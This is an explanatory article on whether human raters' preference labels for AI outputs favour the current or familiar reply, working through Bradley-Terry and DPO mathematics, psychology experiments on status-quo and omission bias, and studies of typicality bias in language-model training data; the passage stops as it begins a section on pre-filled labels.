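# Status-quo bias in human preference labels for AI behaviour

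## What would it mean for a preference label to favour the status quo?

Companies that build AI assistants train and test them partly on preference labels. A preference label records which of two outputs a human rater judged better. Status-quo bias is the tendency to favour an option more than its merits justify because it is the existing or default one. If raters have this bias when they compare AI outputs, their labels will reward an assistant for staying as it is.

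Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives two example replies to a user who is panicking about a presentation tomorrow. In the blunt reply, the assistant tells the user that they will be fine and should practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking. In the warm reply, it acknowledges the stress, suggests one quick run-through now, and advises the user to pick the one or two points that matter most and then rest. Lambert uses the pair to illustrate style, but suppose that the current assistant gives the warm reply, its developer is considering a version that gives the blunt one, and a rater picks the warm reply. The warm reply's advice may well be more useful. But the rater may also have picked it because they are used to assistants that talk this way, or because they saw the word "current" above it on the screen, and the label is the same whatever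 the reason.

### From a rater's choice to a trained model

Developers turned to human judgements because for many tasks nobody can write down a formula for a good result. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a system learns from these judgements instead of from a reward function that an engineer has specified (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Lambert divides the work for language models into three steps. First, the developer trains a model that can respond to users' questions. Next, raters compare replies, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict which reply they will choose. Last, the developer adjusts the language model so that its replies score well on the reward model.

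The rater usually sees a prompt and two replies and compares the replies on a scale. A five-point scale runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". An eight-point scale has no middle, so the rater must favour one reply. Lambert notes that developers who collect graded answers have still reduced them to a binary signal, chosen or rejected, before training the reward model. A slight preference then counts as much as a strong one. A habit of picking the usual option would have the most influence when a rater has no preference between two replies but the scale doesn't allow a tie.

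The Bradley-Terry model connects these choices to scores. It gives each reply a reward r, a number for how good the reply is as an answer to the prompt, and makes the chance of preferring one reply a logistic function of the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two replies with equal rewards are each chosen half the time. If one reply's reward is higher by 1, it is chosen 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 2, 88% of the time. A reply's lead in reward equals the log-odds that it is chosen, which is the natural logarithm of the chance that it is chosen divided by the chance that it is not. The predictions depend only on differences in reward, so adding ten points to every reply's reward would not change them.

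To train the reward model, the developer minimises the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the labelled pairs. A pair adds 0.31 to the loss if the chosen reply scores one point above the rejected one, and 1.31 if the chosen reply scores one point below. Over many similar pairs, the scores settle where the predicted win rate matches the rate in the labels.

In the last step, the developer trains the language model to get a high average reward after subtracting a penalty for moving away from the reference model, which is the model as it stood when this stage of training began. The penalty is β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's probabilities for possible replies have drifted from the reference model's. Developers want a penalty like this because the reward model only approximates what people value, and if they optimise a language model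 too hard against it, the language model learns to score well without giving replies that people value. The penalty also keeps a system near its existing state, but this effect doesn't come from bias in the labels. The developer sets β deliberately, and the penalty would work the same way if every rater were impartial.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, gets by without a separate reward model. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, a paper on correcting for biased raters, go through the derivation. The RLHF objective has an exact solution: the best model gives each reply its probability under the reference model, multiplied by e^(r/β) and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Turn that equation around and the reward of a reply becomes

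r = β × log(probability under the trained model ÷ probability under the reference model) + a constant

The constant is the same for every reply to a given prompt, so it cancels because the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two replies' scores. That leaves only the language model and the labels, so the developer can fit the language model to the labels directly, raising the odds of the chosen reply over the rejected one relative to those odds under the reference model.

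RLHF and DPO work differently, but Ferrara and colleagues point out that both inherit from Bradley-Terry the assumption that each label is a noisy but unbiased measurement of the gap in quality between two replies. Status-quo bias would violate that assumption.

### Status-quo bias and its relatives

Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) note in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* that, in rational choice theory, neither the order of the options nor any label attached to them should affect what a person picks. By that standard, preference labels for AI outputs show status-quo bias if raters choose an output more often when it is the existing or default one than they would choose the same output when it is not. A single preference label is not enough to detect this bias, because the definition compares a rater's choice with the one they would have made had the two outputs changed places.

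Several other things produce the same pattern of choices, or part of it, and an audit that confuses them will recommend the wrong remedy.

Omission bias is the bias most closely related to status-quo bias. Baron and Ritov, in *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality*, define it as a preference for harm caused by omissions over equal or lesser harm caused by acts. Keeping things as they are normally means doing nothing, so the two biases tend to occur together. An earlier paper, *Status-quo and omission biases* (Ritov and Baron, 1992), separated them with cases in which things change unless somebody acts. In one, Frank's investment manager asks whether he would object to moving his money from one company's shares to another's. Frank does not object, and his holding changes. Henry is asked the same kind of question, objects, and keeps what he had. A preference for the current state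 favours Henry's choice, while a preference for inaction favours Frank's. An AI agent can face the same choice. If a user's mail program is due to delete old messages tonight, an agent that does nothing lets the mailbox change, while an agent that intervenes preserves it.

Unlike the rest, loss aversion is a proposed cause of status-quo bias. The theory, as Ritov and Baron summarise it, is that people take the current state as a reference point and give more weight to what they would lose by leaving it than to what they would gain. Suppose the warm reply has one more unit of sympathy than the blunt one and one fewer unit of brevity, the rater values sympathy and brevity equally, and losses count double. If the rater starts with the warm reply, switching loses a unit of sympathy, which counts as two, and gains only one of brevity. The same happens in reverse if the rater starts with the blunt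 reply. The rater therefore keeps the starting reply in both cases, even though the two are equally good by the rater's own standards.

People can like the familiar without comparing it to a reference point. In the mere-exposure effect, people evaluate a thing more favourably the more often they have encountered it. Blanchar (2016), in a dissertation on the subject, reasoned that this should give the status quo an advantage, since the familiar is usually also the way things are. With AI outputs, however, a new model may write in the style raters know best, and raters who like that style will then favour the new model over the existing one.

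Finally, a rater may prefer the existing option for good reasons. It may be better, people may know from experience how it fails, and users may have built habits and software around it that a change would break. Which of these reasons should count depends on the question. A rater deciding which of two policies the assistant should follow from now on has to consider what would be lost by switching. A rater judging which of two replies better answers a prompt does not, because nobody has proposed a switch. The same preference for the existing option could therefore be sound in the first case and biased in the second.

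### Four things that can play the status quo

In a comparison of AI outputs, "the status quo" can refer to at least four different features, which do not necessarily all belong to the same output.

A tag or a default setting is the most literal way to mark an option as the status quo. The rater reads that one output comes from the current version, or finds one option already selected. Comparing two replies to one prompt doesn't require such a tag, but interfaces for ordinary users have come close to one. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) reports that in May 2023 ChatGPT let users regenerate a reply and then say whether the second was better than the original, worse or the same. The original was plainly the incumbent, but the user had just asked to replace it, presumably out of some dissatisfaction, so those labels could easily lean against it. In *Give users an option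 to opt out of response selection*, a complaint on OpenAI's forum, a user quoted a later prompt: "You're giving feedback on a new version of ChatGPT. Which response do you prefer?" Users who read that learn that something is new, but not which reply it is. Google's *Feedback policies* describes a plainer arrangement in AI Studio, where users occasionally see two responses side by side and choose the one they prefer.

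Familiar wording can lead raters to favour the status quo even when no tag identifies it. Typicality bias is a preference for familiar or predictable text over other text of equal quality. Raters gain some of this familiarity from their other reading and may gain more while labelling. Lambert explains that when raters judge every turn of a long conversation, it usually continues from the reply they chose. By the fifth turn, a rater sees four replies they chose earlier, and a new one in a different style may jar. Whether this affects labels is a guess, though Lambert lists how repetitive labelling shifts a rater's preferences among the field's open questions.

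The status quo can also mean refusal, or more generally inaction by an AI system. Declining a request leaves the user's situation unchanged. An agent that notices a wrong date in a shared calendar can correct it, ask first or leave it alone, and leaving it alone keeps the calendar as it was. A rater with a strong omission bias would be lenient about any harm that follows from leaving the date wrong. But refusal preserves the status quo only in the world outside the system. If the current assistant answers questions about medication doses and a proposed version declines them, refusal is a change to the product.

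The fourth candidate meaning is that raters favour replies that defend existing arrangements. An assistant asked whether voting should be compulsory can defend the current law or argue for changing it, and raters may prefer the defence because it endorses what they live with. A reply in favour of compulsory voting defends the current law in Australia but calls for reform in Britain, so developers would need to know where raters live to check labels for this effect.

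### The bias term

Bradley-Terry can accommodate a bias with one extra quantity. Ferrara and colleagues assume that a rater responds to a perceived reward, which is the true reward plus an amount θ whenever the reply has some attribute. Let m be 1 for an output that carries the mark of the status quo and 0 for one that does not. Then

log-odds of choosing A over B = [r(A) − r(B)] + θ × [m(A) − m(B)]

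If both outputs carry the mark, or neither does, the second bracket is zero and the rater judges on quality alone. θ is positive if the rater favours the status quo and negative if the rater favours whatever is new. Ferrara and colleagues' experiments covered the name signed under a reply, its length and its formatting, so using θ for status-quo marking is an extension by analogy. Researchers do not seem to have randomised which AI output is presented as the current one and then measured the effect on training labels, so the values of θ below are illustrations.

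If the two replies to the nervous speaker are equally good and θ is 0.5, the log-odds in favour of the current reply are 0 + 0.5. Since σ(0.5) is 0.62, the current reply wins 62% of the comparisons instead of 50%, simply because it is the current one. If the new reply is better by 0.3, impartial raters would choose it 57% of the time. With θ at 0.5, its log-odds are 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, and it wins only 45%. The new reply wins most comparisons only if its lead in quality exceeds θ.

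| Quality lead of the new output | Its win rate at θ = 0 | θ = 0.25 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 44% | 38% | 27% |
| 0.3 | 57% | 51% | 45% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 56% | 50% | 38% |
| 1 | 73% | 68% | 62% | 50% |

Samuelson and Zeckhauser extrapolated from their experiments that an incumbent who would otherwise tie an election would win it by 59% to 41%, which corresponds to a θ of about 0.36. Their subjects were choosing among things like investments, so the figure may not carry over to chatbot replies, but it suggests that a value like 0.5 is not absurd. The table also shows that a large improvement still wins at any plausible θ, though by a smaller margin than it deserves. Small improvements can lose, and much of the routine work on an assistant consists of small improvements.

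When an output carries several marks of the status quo, each can have its own θ, and the terms add up. Suppose the current reply has a tag that adds 0.2 to its advantage with raters and familiar wording that adds 0.3. The total advantage is 0.5, which gives the same 62% as if all of it came from the tag. But removing the tag would eliminate less than half of this advantage, because the familiar wording would remain.

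Collecting more labels reduces random error, but it does not remove a bias that raters share. Raters misread, click carelessly and have tastes of their own, and these errors can favour either version. With 100 labels on equally good pairs, the share of wins for the current version has a standard error of about five percentage points; with 10,000 it is half a point. Ferrara and colleagues use MultiPref, a public collection with 30,847 judgements from 227 raters after ties are set aside. If those judgements were independent, the standard error would be under a third of a point. But the standard error measures only the scatter around the value the labels are converging on. If raters share a θ of 0.5, that value is 62% instead of 50%, however many labels are collected.

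Raters differ in θ, so we can write each rater's θ as a common average plus a personal deviation. If half of them lean towards the status quo by 0.5 and half lean away from it by 0.5, their pooled labels on equally good pairs split evenly and the biases cancel. Averaging over more raters removes the deviations in roughly this way, but the common average remains because every rater's θ includes it.

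Taking a majority vote makes the error more likely. In the example where the new reply is better by 0.3 and θ is 0.5, a single rater picks the inferior current reply 55% of the time. The majority of 101 independent raters with the same θ picks it about 84% of the time, and the majority of 1,001 almost always does. Agreement among raters, ordinarily a sign of good data, would here reflect a shared bias toward the current reply. A reward model fitted to these labels will score the current reply 0.2 above the better one, and a developer cannot tell from the labels alone whether that gap comes from quality or from θ.

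## What have experiments on people shown about favouring the status quo?

The best-known evidence for status-quo bias comes from students choosing investments, jobs and budgets on paper. By contrast, a rater comparing two chatbot replies owns neither, will not have to live with the one they pick, and can pick the new one as easily as the old one. How much of the bias should carry over to preference labels depends on how much of it came from ownership, consequences and the difficulty of switching.

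### The original experiments

Samuelson and Zeckhauser gave a questionnaire to 486 students, most of them in the first year of an MBA. Each question had a neutral version, which listed the options as equals, and several status-quo versions, each with a different option as the existing one. No student saw two versions of the same question. In the neutral version of the investment question, the student has inherited a large sum from a great-uncle and must choose how to invest it. In the status-quo versions, the student has inherited a portfolio with a significant part already invested in one of the options, and reads that taxes and commissions on any change would be insignificant.

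Students could choose among four investments. Shares in a moderate-risk company had a 50% chance of rising 30% over the year, a 20% chance of staying level and a 30% chance of falling 20%. Shares in a high-risk company had a 40% chance of doubling, a 30% chance of staying level and a 30% chance of falling 40%. Treasury debt offered a nearly certain 9% return, and municipal bonds offered 6% tax-free.

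| Option | Share choosing it when it was the status quo | In the neutral version | When another option was the status quo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate-risk company | 39% | 32% | 29% |
| High-risk company | 28% | 18% | 21% |
| Treasury debt | 29% | 18% | 17% |
| Municipal bonds | 47% | 32% | 21% |

Every option was most popular when it was the status quo. Only 28 students answered the neutral version, so the smaller gaps could easily be due to chance. Across the questionnaire, though, 46 of 66 options were most popular as the status quo, less popular in the neutral version and least popular when another option was the status quo.

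Samuelson and Zeckhauser also ran versions with two options, which are closer to a preference label. When students had only the two companies to choose from, 63% chose the moderate-risk one if they already held it, and 44% chose it if they already held the other. The status quo adds the bias term θ to the moderate-risk company's log-odds in the first case and subtracts it in the second, so the two log-odds differ by 2θ. They are 0.52 and −0.25, which makes θ about 0.39.

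The same calculation for all twelve pairs in the questionnaire gives values from −0.25 to 1.35, with a median of about 0.35. Each value comes from a few dozen students, so much of the spread is noise, but the extremes may reflect real differences between the questions. The highest value comes from a question about an academic choosing between a job on the East Coast and one on the West Coast, one of which they already have. The two lowest come from questions about choosing the colour of a car.

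A rater who picks the best of several replies might show a larger bias. Samuelson and Zeckhauser fitted a straight line to their results, in which an option's share as the status quo is 0.177 plus 0.83 times its neutral share. This line gives the 59% for an incumbent in an otherwise tied election, and 38.5% for an option that would win 25% of a four-way choice. Being the status quo therefore raises the incumbent's share by less than a fifth and the other option's by more than half. But when they tested whether the number of options changed the line, they found no significant difference. The second option's relative gain is larger because its neutral share is lower.

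It is also hard to tell how much of the effect came from the status quo itself. The status-quo option always came first in its list, so its position may have contributed. The wording also differed between versions. In a question about a road-safety budget, the neutral version offers a split of 60% for car safety and 40% for highway safety. If the current split is 70/30, the same option is described as a 10% cut to car safety and a matching rise for highway safety. Students may have kept the current budget partly because it was the easiest to picture. A rater who reads two complete replies, one of them tagged "current", does not have to picture either option.

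### What happened when others repeated them

Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of the questions on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where people do small online tasks for pay. Its workers are more like raters than MBA students are. The researchers ran two rounds, with 311 and 316 participants, and registered their hypotheses and analyses in advance. They used only the four-option versions, put the options in random order so that position would not bias the results, and required participants to identify the status quo correctly before choosing.

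The road-safety budget produced the strongest bias. In both rounds, the odds of choosing any split were at least about 2.5 times as high when it was the current one as when another split was. The ratios ran from 1.7 to 3.2 for investments and from 1.8 to 4.9 for jobs, though some of the differences were not statistically significant. Xiao and colleagues count all three questions as successful replications.

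The car question mostly failed to show a bias towards the status quo. In this question, the buyer has ordered a car and the dealer rings to say that one in a particular colour is available. In the first round, no colour was significantly more popular as the status quo than as an alternative to it. In the second round, tan and red were, but silver was less popular as the status quo. Xiao and colleagues point out that changing the colour takes one word to the dealer, that the buyer is certain to get what they ask for, and that most people already know which colours they like. They could not tell from their data which of these mattered. Similarly, in the original study, Samuelson and Zeckhauser found a consistent effect for car colours only when there were four colours to choose from.

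Samuelson and Zeckhauser found that the bias was weaker when people had a stronger preference. A "current" tag would therefore probably matter more when raters compare two long answers about a contract dispute than when they compare two short replies to a simple question. A rater without legal training may have no firm view of which contract answer is better, as with the safety budget. With the short replies, as with picking a car colour, the rater can see everything relevant and change their mind with one click.

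### Choices outside the laboratory

Harvard employees could change their health plan every year, and about 3% did so each year. Because employees might just have liked their plans, Samuelson and Zeckhauser compared long-standing employees with newcomers of the same age, who were choosing for the first time. Among employees aged 32 to 41, 12% of newcomers chose Blue Cross/Blue Shield, the established plan, compared with 33% of those who had enrolled before 1980. Among those aged 52 to 61, the figures were 25% and 50%. For the two groups to match, more than ten times as many employees would have had to switch plans each year.

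Some of those who stayed probably did so for a good reason, since Blue Cross let members choose their own doctors and keep seeing them, while the rival plans were health maintenance organisations. When a cheaper Blue Cross plan with the same freedom appeared in 1985, 466 members of the standard plan moved to it in one year, so they were willing to switch when they could keep their doctors. Raters have nothing like this at stake, so the health-plan figures are a poor guide to the size of any bias in their labels.

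The pension data are weaker evidence of status-quo bias. University staff could change, at no cost, how they divided new contributions between a stock fund and a fund of bonds and similar assets, and only 28% of those surveyed had ever done so. But newcomers mostly chose splits similar to those of existing staff of the same age, so there was little difference for a bias to explain.

Blind tests come closer to labelling because drinkers, like labellers, only have to say which option is better. In 1980 the Schlitz brewery served unmarked glasses of Schlitz and Budweiser on live television to panels of 100 confirmed Budweiser drinkers, and between 45% and 55% preferred Schlitz. The drinkers would also have split about evenly if they could not tell the beers apart, in which case they were loyal to the name. In Coca-Cola's blind tests, tasters preferred the new recipe by a large margin, but once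 customers knew which was which, the old recipe outsold the new one three to one.

### Keeping things as they are, or doing nothing

A rater must choose one reply or the other, so a preference for doing nothing would not affect an ordinary comparison. Ritov and Baron tested how much of status-quo bias comes from that preference.

They first studied regret, by asking twenty students to read five stories like the one about Frank and Henry. Each story ended equally badly for everyone in it, and the students ranked the people by how bad they would feel. Fourteen usually thought the person who had acted to prevent a change would feel worse than the one who had let it happen, and four usually thought the opposite.

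In a second experiment, fifty students chose between pairs of student loans, library rules, bank accounts, restaurant vouchers and insurance policies. Ritov and Baron varied which option was the existing one and, separately, which one the student would get by doing nothing. When a student's choice changed with which option they would get by doing nothing, it favoured that option 72% of the time. When it changed with which option was the existing one, it favoured the existing option only 51% of the time, which is no better than chance.

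That average includes versions in which the student had to press a key for either option, as a rater does. In these versions, which are the most relevant to raters, 62% of the changed choices favoured the status quo, a significant departure from an even split. The effect is still small, because choices changed in only about a quarter of the comparisons across all versions. If the same was true in these, calling an option the status quo raised its share by about six percentage points, which means a θ of about 0.25 for two equally good options.

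Later work partly supports a separate status-quo bias. In *Reference points and omission bias*, Baron and Ritov (1994) found a bias towards the status quo that was independent of the bias towards inaction. They also cite experiments by Schweitzer that found status-quo bias where neither option was an omission. However, they say their 1992 paper found no preference for the status quo when both options required action, which does not match the 62% in that paper. Whichever is right, there is less evidence for a pure status-quo bias than for a bias towards doing nothing.

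Ritov and Baron ran a third experiment, with a task more like rating than choosing. Students filled in a missing number, such as the price of a service, so that two options would be equally attractive. Telling them that one option was the status quo had no effect on the numbers they gave. Asking raters how good each reply is may therefore produce less bias than asking which one they would choose, even if the screen shows the same tags.

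### Why people favour the status quo, and whether a rater would

Loss aversion is the standard explanation for status-quo bias. In another of Samuelson and Zeckhauser's questions, students imagined running a consulting firm that could move between an older office and a newer, better-placed one. Those in the older office would pay about 10% of the newer office's rent for the improvement. Those in the newer office wanted a rent cut of about 22% to give it up. People who already have something seem to value it more, as loss aversion predicts.

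A rater has nothing to give up, but loss aversion could still affect their judgment if the tag makes them treat the current reply as the reference point and look for what the new one lacks. In *Loss aversion and status quo label bias* (2010), Moshinsky and Bar-Hillel changed only which policy people were told was the status quo. Their design is the nearest match to a rater comparing two policies for an AI system, and Xiao and colleagues cite the study in support of the loss-aversion account. But loss aversion cannot fully explain the bias, because Samuelson and Zeckhauser also found it in questions that did not present the options as gains and losses, such as the one about the road-safety budget.

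David Gal has proposed that people with no clear preference stay where they are unless they have a reason to move. This explanation, inertia, does not involve losses. Ritov and Baron's results fit it well, because people favoured inaction even when it led to change. In labelling, inertia predicts no bias when the rater has to click one of two buttons. It predicts a bias when the form opens with the current reply already selected, or when the rater can keep the current version by skipping the comparison.

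Raters seldom learn what happened after they chose, so they have little reason to regret approving a change. They might still fear being wrong if their employer checks their labels against those of other raters, and the current reply might then feel easier to defend.

People may favour the status quo because keeping what somebody has already chosen takes less effort than thinking through the options. This explanation applies to raters at least as well as to students. Raters paid per comparison earn more by deciding quickly, and a "current" tag lets them decide without reading closely. If effort is the cause, the bias should grow as replies get longer and harder to judge, and shrink when raters get more time or better pay for each label.

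A rater might also reason that the current version must be good because the developer chose to release it. Samuelson and Zeckhauser suggest students may have thought this way about the safety budget. This reasoning isn't necessarily a mistake, but it makes the label less useful to the developer, who already knows which version it released and wants the rater's own view of the replies. The same reasoning could favour the new version, since software companies usually say an update is an improvement.

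Eidelman and Crandall describe a less deliberate version of the same thing. In Xiao and colleagues' summary of their work, people often assume without thinking that whatever exists is good, and that whatever has lasted is good too. People can do this even when they own nothing and lose nothing by switching, so it should affect raters as much as anybody. If it does, "in use for two years" should help a reply more than "in use since Monday". To tell this habit apart from reasoning about the release, a developer could tell raters that a coin toss decided which reply got the tag. Raters who had been reasoning from the release would then have no grounds to favour the tagged reply, but those who preferred it without thinking might still do so.

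Some evidence suggests a bias towards action instead. Ritov and Baron report from an earlier study that people favour acting over not acting when they see the decision maker as responsible for those affected. Feelings about outcomes are also less one-sided than the work on regret suggests. Baron and Ritov asked 62 students to compare two investors who reached the same result, one by switching shares and the other by keeping them. When the result was the worse of the two possible results, about two-thirds thought the investor who had kept the shares would feel better. When it was the better one, more than half thought the investor who had switched would feel better, although this lead was not statistically significant. A rater who believes their work is meant to improve the assistant may feel responsible for helping it change and lean towards the new reply, in which case a "current" tag could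 have a negative θ.

### What should carry over to labelling

A reasonable guess for θ is between 0 and 0.4 when the tag is on one of two complete replies. The top of that range is close to the typical value for pairs in Samuelson and Zeckhauser's questionnaire, where position and wording also helped the status quo. Ritov and Baron's 0.25 is probably the better guide, because both options in their choices took a keypress. For easy comparisons, θ should be near zero, as it was for the car colours. Because of the action bias, a negative θ can't be ruled out until someone measures it with raters.

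Larger effects are possible if raters can submit a label by doing nothing, such as by leaving the current reply selected, because people have a strong bias towards omissions. The high values for jobs and health plans should not carry over, because a rater does not have to move house or find a new doctor.

A rater's own earlier choices might also act as a status quo, for example when a conversation continues from the reply they picked. Samuelson and Zeckhauser tested this kind of effect with students who leased aircraft for an airline two years in a row and could change the fleet between years at no charge. In the clearest version, 87% leased a large fleet in the first year when the forecast was good. Among students who had planned for a bad first year, only 66% leased a large fleet when the second year's forecast was good. But only two of the four versions gave significant results, and in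 one of the others the difference was in the opposite direction to the one predicted. Raters may plausibly become attached to their earlier picks, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that people are affected by being told what the status quo is.

Asking raters whether the tag influenced them probably won't reveal whether it did. When Samuelson and Zeckhauser explained their results to the students afterwards, most accepted that the group had shown the bias but seemed unaware that they might have it themselves.

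## Do raters favour familiar answers, or the model they already know?

No published experiment seems to have swapped a "current" tag between two AI replies and measured how raters' labels changed. The closest experiments on AI text swap the tags "human" and "AI" instead.

In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), people judged which passages were more faithful to a literary style. AI-written passages won 47.8% of the choices when the tags were correct and 61.5% when the tags were swapped. Half the difference in log-odds gives a θ of about 0.28 for the word "human". *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (2024) also found that texts gained support when tagged "Human Generated" and lost it when tagged "AI Generated", although participants could not tell which texts people had written. One word can therefore shift preferences by an amount within the 0 to 0.4 range that seemed reasonable for a "current"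 tag. The effect of "current" would probably be smaller, because many people have strong views about machine writing but few have any about version numbers.

### Typicality bias

Raters might also favour familiar answers when the screen shows no tag. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that they do, and that this helps to explain why chatbots so often give the same answers. They draw partly on psychology, citing the mere-exposure effect and evidence that people find text truer and better when it is easy to process.

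To measure familiarity, the researchers use the probability that a base model gives to a text. A base model has learned to predict text but has had no training as an assistant, so the text it finds likely resembles much of what people have already written. The reward behind a rater's choice is then

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α × log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here x is the prompt, y is the reply, r_true is how useful the reply really is, and π_ref(y | x) is the base model's probability for the reply. The noise term ε depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when a rater compares two replies. If α is positive, raters prefer the more predictable of two equally useful replies. The α term is a bonus like θ, but it grows with predictability, whereas θ is an all-or-nothing bonus for a mark.

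*Verbalized Sampling* estimates α from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated individual replies for correctness and overall helpfulness. The researchers formed 6,874 pairs of replies to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and counted the reply rated more helpful as the preferred one. They fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the difference in average log-probability per token (a word or part of one). α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5. The standard error was 0.07 in both cases, so chance is not a plausible explanation. A lead of one standard deviation in predictability multiplied a reply's odds of being preferred by 1.42 to 1.47, enough to win about 59% of comparisons that would otherwise be even.

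A second fit used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for differences in correctness. It gave 0.46 and 0.49.

The researchers also checked how often five smaller base models gave the higher probability to the reply labelled as better. Across four preference datasets, the models did so 51.6% to 61.7% of the time. The lowest rates, 51.6% to 56.4%, were on a dataset in which people compared summaries. GPT-4 labelled another of the datasets, so the agreement there is not evidence about human raters.

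### Familiarity or quality?

The fit does not fully separate familiarity from quality, because correctness is its only measure of quality. If a reply is correct but rambling or incomplete, raters will mark it down for helpfulness, and a base model may well assign it a lower probability too, since most published prose is better organised. α would then be positive even if no rater cared about familiarity.

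Equal ratings can also hide differences. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) compared ratings with direct preferences in a successor to HelpSteer and found that annotators consistently preferred one reply in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores. Two replies with equal correctness scores may likewise differ in correctness. The fits also don't control for length, which can affect both a rater's opinion and a model's average probability. The agreement figures for the four datasets are weaker evidence than the fits because they don't hold quality constant at all.

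A better test would use texts that differ in predictability but match in quality. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tried to make such pairs with Zephyr, a small open model, and could not. They first prompted the model for stories that it would give a probability under 10%, but the stories were no less predictable than usual. They then raised the sampling temperature, which makes a model choose unlikely words more often. This lowered predictability in 19 of 20 pairs but damaged some of the stories. In one, a map shows a river, and the next line says the river has not existed for centuries. Finally, they picked more and less predictable stories from the model's ordinary output, but some of the less predictable ones again made no sense.

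The two authors read eight of these pairs without knowing which story was which. Three of the less predictable stories scored 2 or below out of 5 for coherence, compared with one of the more predictable ones, and the authors preferred the more predictable story in six of the eight pairs. Eight pairs are too few to settle the question, especially since the authors had chosen four of them for their wide gaps in predictability. Still, their choices fit the pattern that Zhang and colleagues attribute to bias, and they probably had good reasons for them.

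Familiarity also seems to matter less when raters can check the answer. Roy, Bhatia and Eger (2026), in *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics*, built pairs of images in which the more familiar one is wrong. In one pair, the prompt describes an animal beside a pond, with a single small branch behind it. The correct image shows a cockroach, while the other shows a cat but gets the branch wrong. Automatic scoring methods often rated the familiar image higher, while human judgements stayed closer to the prompt. These annotators were researchers and graduate students checking images against a description, so paid raters choosing between two poems might be more swayed by familiarity.

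On balance α is probably above zero for human raters, but 0.57 is likely to be too high as an estimate of bias alone.

### From α to less varied output

Even a modest α can make a model's output more uniform. In the exact solution to the RLHF objective, a reply's reward enters as the factor e^(r/β). If the base model is also the reference model, adding α × log π_ref to the reward multiplies each probability by a further π_ref^(α/β). The result is

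trained probability ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ × e^(r_true/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Equally good replies have the same last factor, so only the power γ changes their relative odds. Suppose the base model produces one coffee joke three times as often as another that is just as funny. If γ is 2, the trained model produces it nine times as often as the other. With a large enough γ, the trained model produces the first joke almost every time.

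The derivation gives the direction of the effect, but the HelpSteer estimate must be adjusted for reply length before it is used in the formula. The estimate applies to the average log-probability per token, while π_ref in the formula is the probability of the whole reply. For a reply of T tokens, the exponent γ should therefore be 1 + α/(Tβ). With α at 0.57 and β at 0.1, γ is 1.29 for a 20-token joke and 1.03 for a 200-token answer, which means much weaker sharpening than the 6.7 given by the uncorrected formula.

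Trained models tend to repeat themselves. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Claude 4 Sonnet answered "California" 95 of the 100 times it was asked to name a US state. With the technique the paper is named after, which asks for a list of states with a probability for each, "California" came up only 5 times and the answers covered 20 states, so the model had not lost its wider range.

This repetition can have causes other than raters' taste. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) review several in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*. In one case, researchers traced an open model's recurring lighthouses and characters named Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. A model can pick up a habit like that by imitating examples, without any preference labels.

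### Is the judge its twin?

In their main experiment, Nik Khah and Bahreini tested whether the training that makes a model's writing more predictable also makes the model prefer predictable writing. They followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, from the base model through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, to DPO. The models from all the stages wrote a total of 1,389 short stories in response to ten prompts.

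The writing did become more predictable. Measured with the other family's base model, Zephyr's stories were 24.9% less surprising per token after supervised fine-tuning and 24.0% less after DPO. For OLMo-2 the figures were 9.2% and 7.0%. By this measure, almost all of the change came before the models had trained on any preference labels, so typicality bias in the labels cannot be its main cause in these two families. DPO instead made each family's stories more predictable to that family's own final model, so each family ended up with something like its own style.

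Each model then judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family. The researchers showed every pair in both orders, recorded the probability the judge gave each answer, and adjusted for length. When the judges were asked which story was better, no trained judge's estimated preference for the more predictable story was even one percentage point stronger than its base model's. The estimates are uncertain because there were only ten prompts, but the upper 95% bound on the difference was only about five points for the pairs with the widest gaps in predictability.

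The question "Which is more creative?" worked badly. After supervised fine-tuning, Zephyr preferred a story with its words scrambled to the original 87% of the time. Every judge passed the same check when asked which story was better, so those results are more trustworthy. But each pair compared stories from two training stages, so a preference for predictable writing would look much like a preference for the work of an earlier or later stage.

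The study implies little about human raters, because every judge in the main experiment was a language model. It does show that a model's output is a poor guide to its preferences, so the sameness of chatbot writing does not prove that the people who rated it like sameness. The study might also count slightly against a strong typicality bias in the DPO labels, since a model trained on such labels could have learned to prefer typical text. But DPO changes what a model writes, and that preference need not carry over to how it judges other writers. Human raters also get used to a style by reading it, and the experiment had no equivalent of reading one assistant's replies all day.

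Even a strong typicality bias wouldn't necessarily favour the current model over its successor. Both have gone through post-training, and if their replies are about equally predictable to a base model, the two α terms cancel. The bias favours the current model only if the new one's replies are less predictable. Attachment to one assistant's house style would be a separate effect. A developer could look for it by asking long-standing users and newcomers to judge the same replies without telling them which model wrote each one, much as Samuelson and Zeckhauser compared established Harvard employees with new ones.

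### Labels that arrive filled in

In some annotation work, software suggests a label, which acts as a default that a person confirms or changes. Experiments on this practice have covered document labels, not preferences between AI replies, but the annotators come from the same online marketplaces as many raters.

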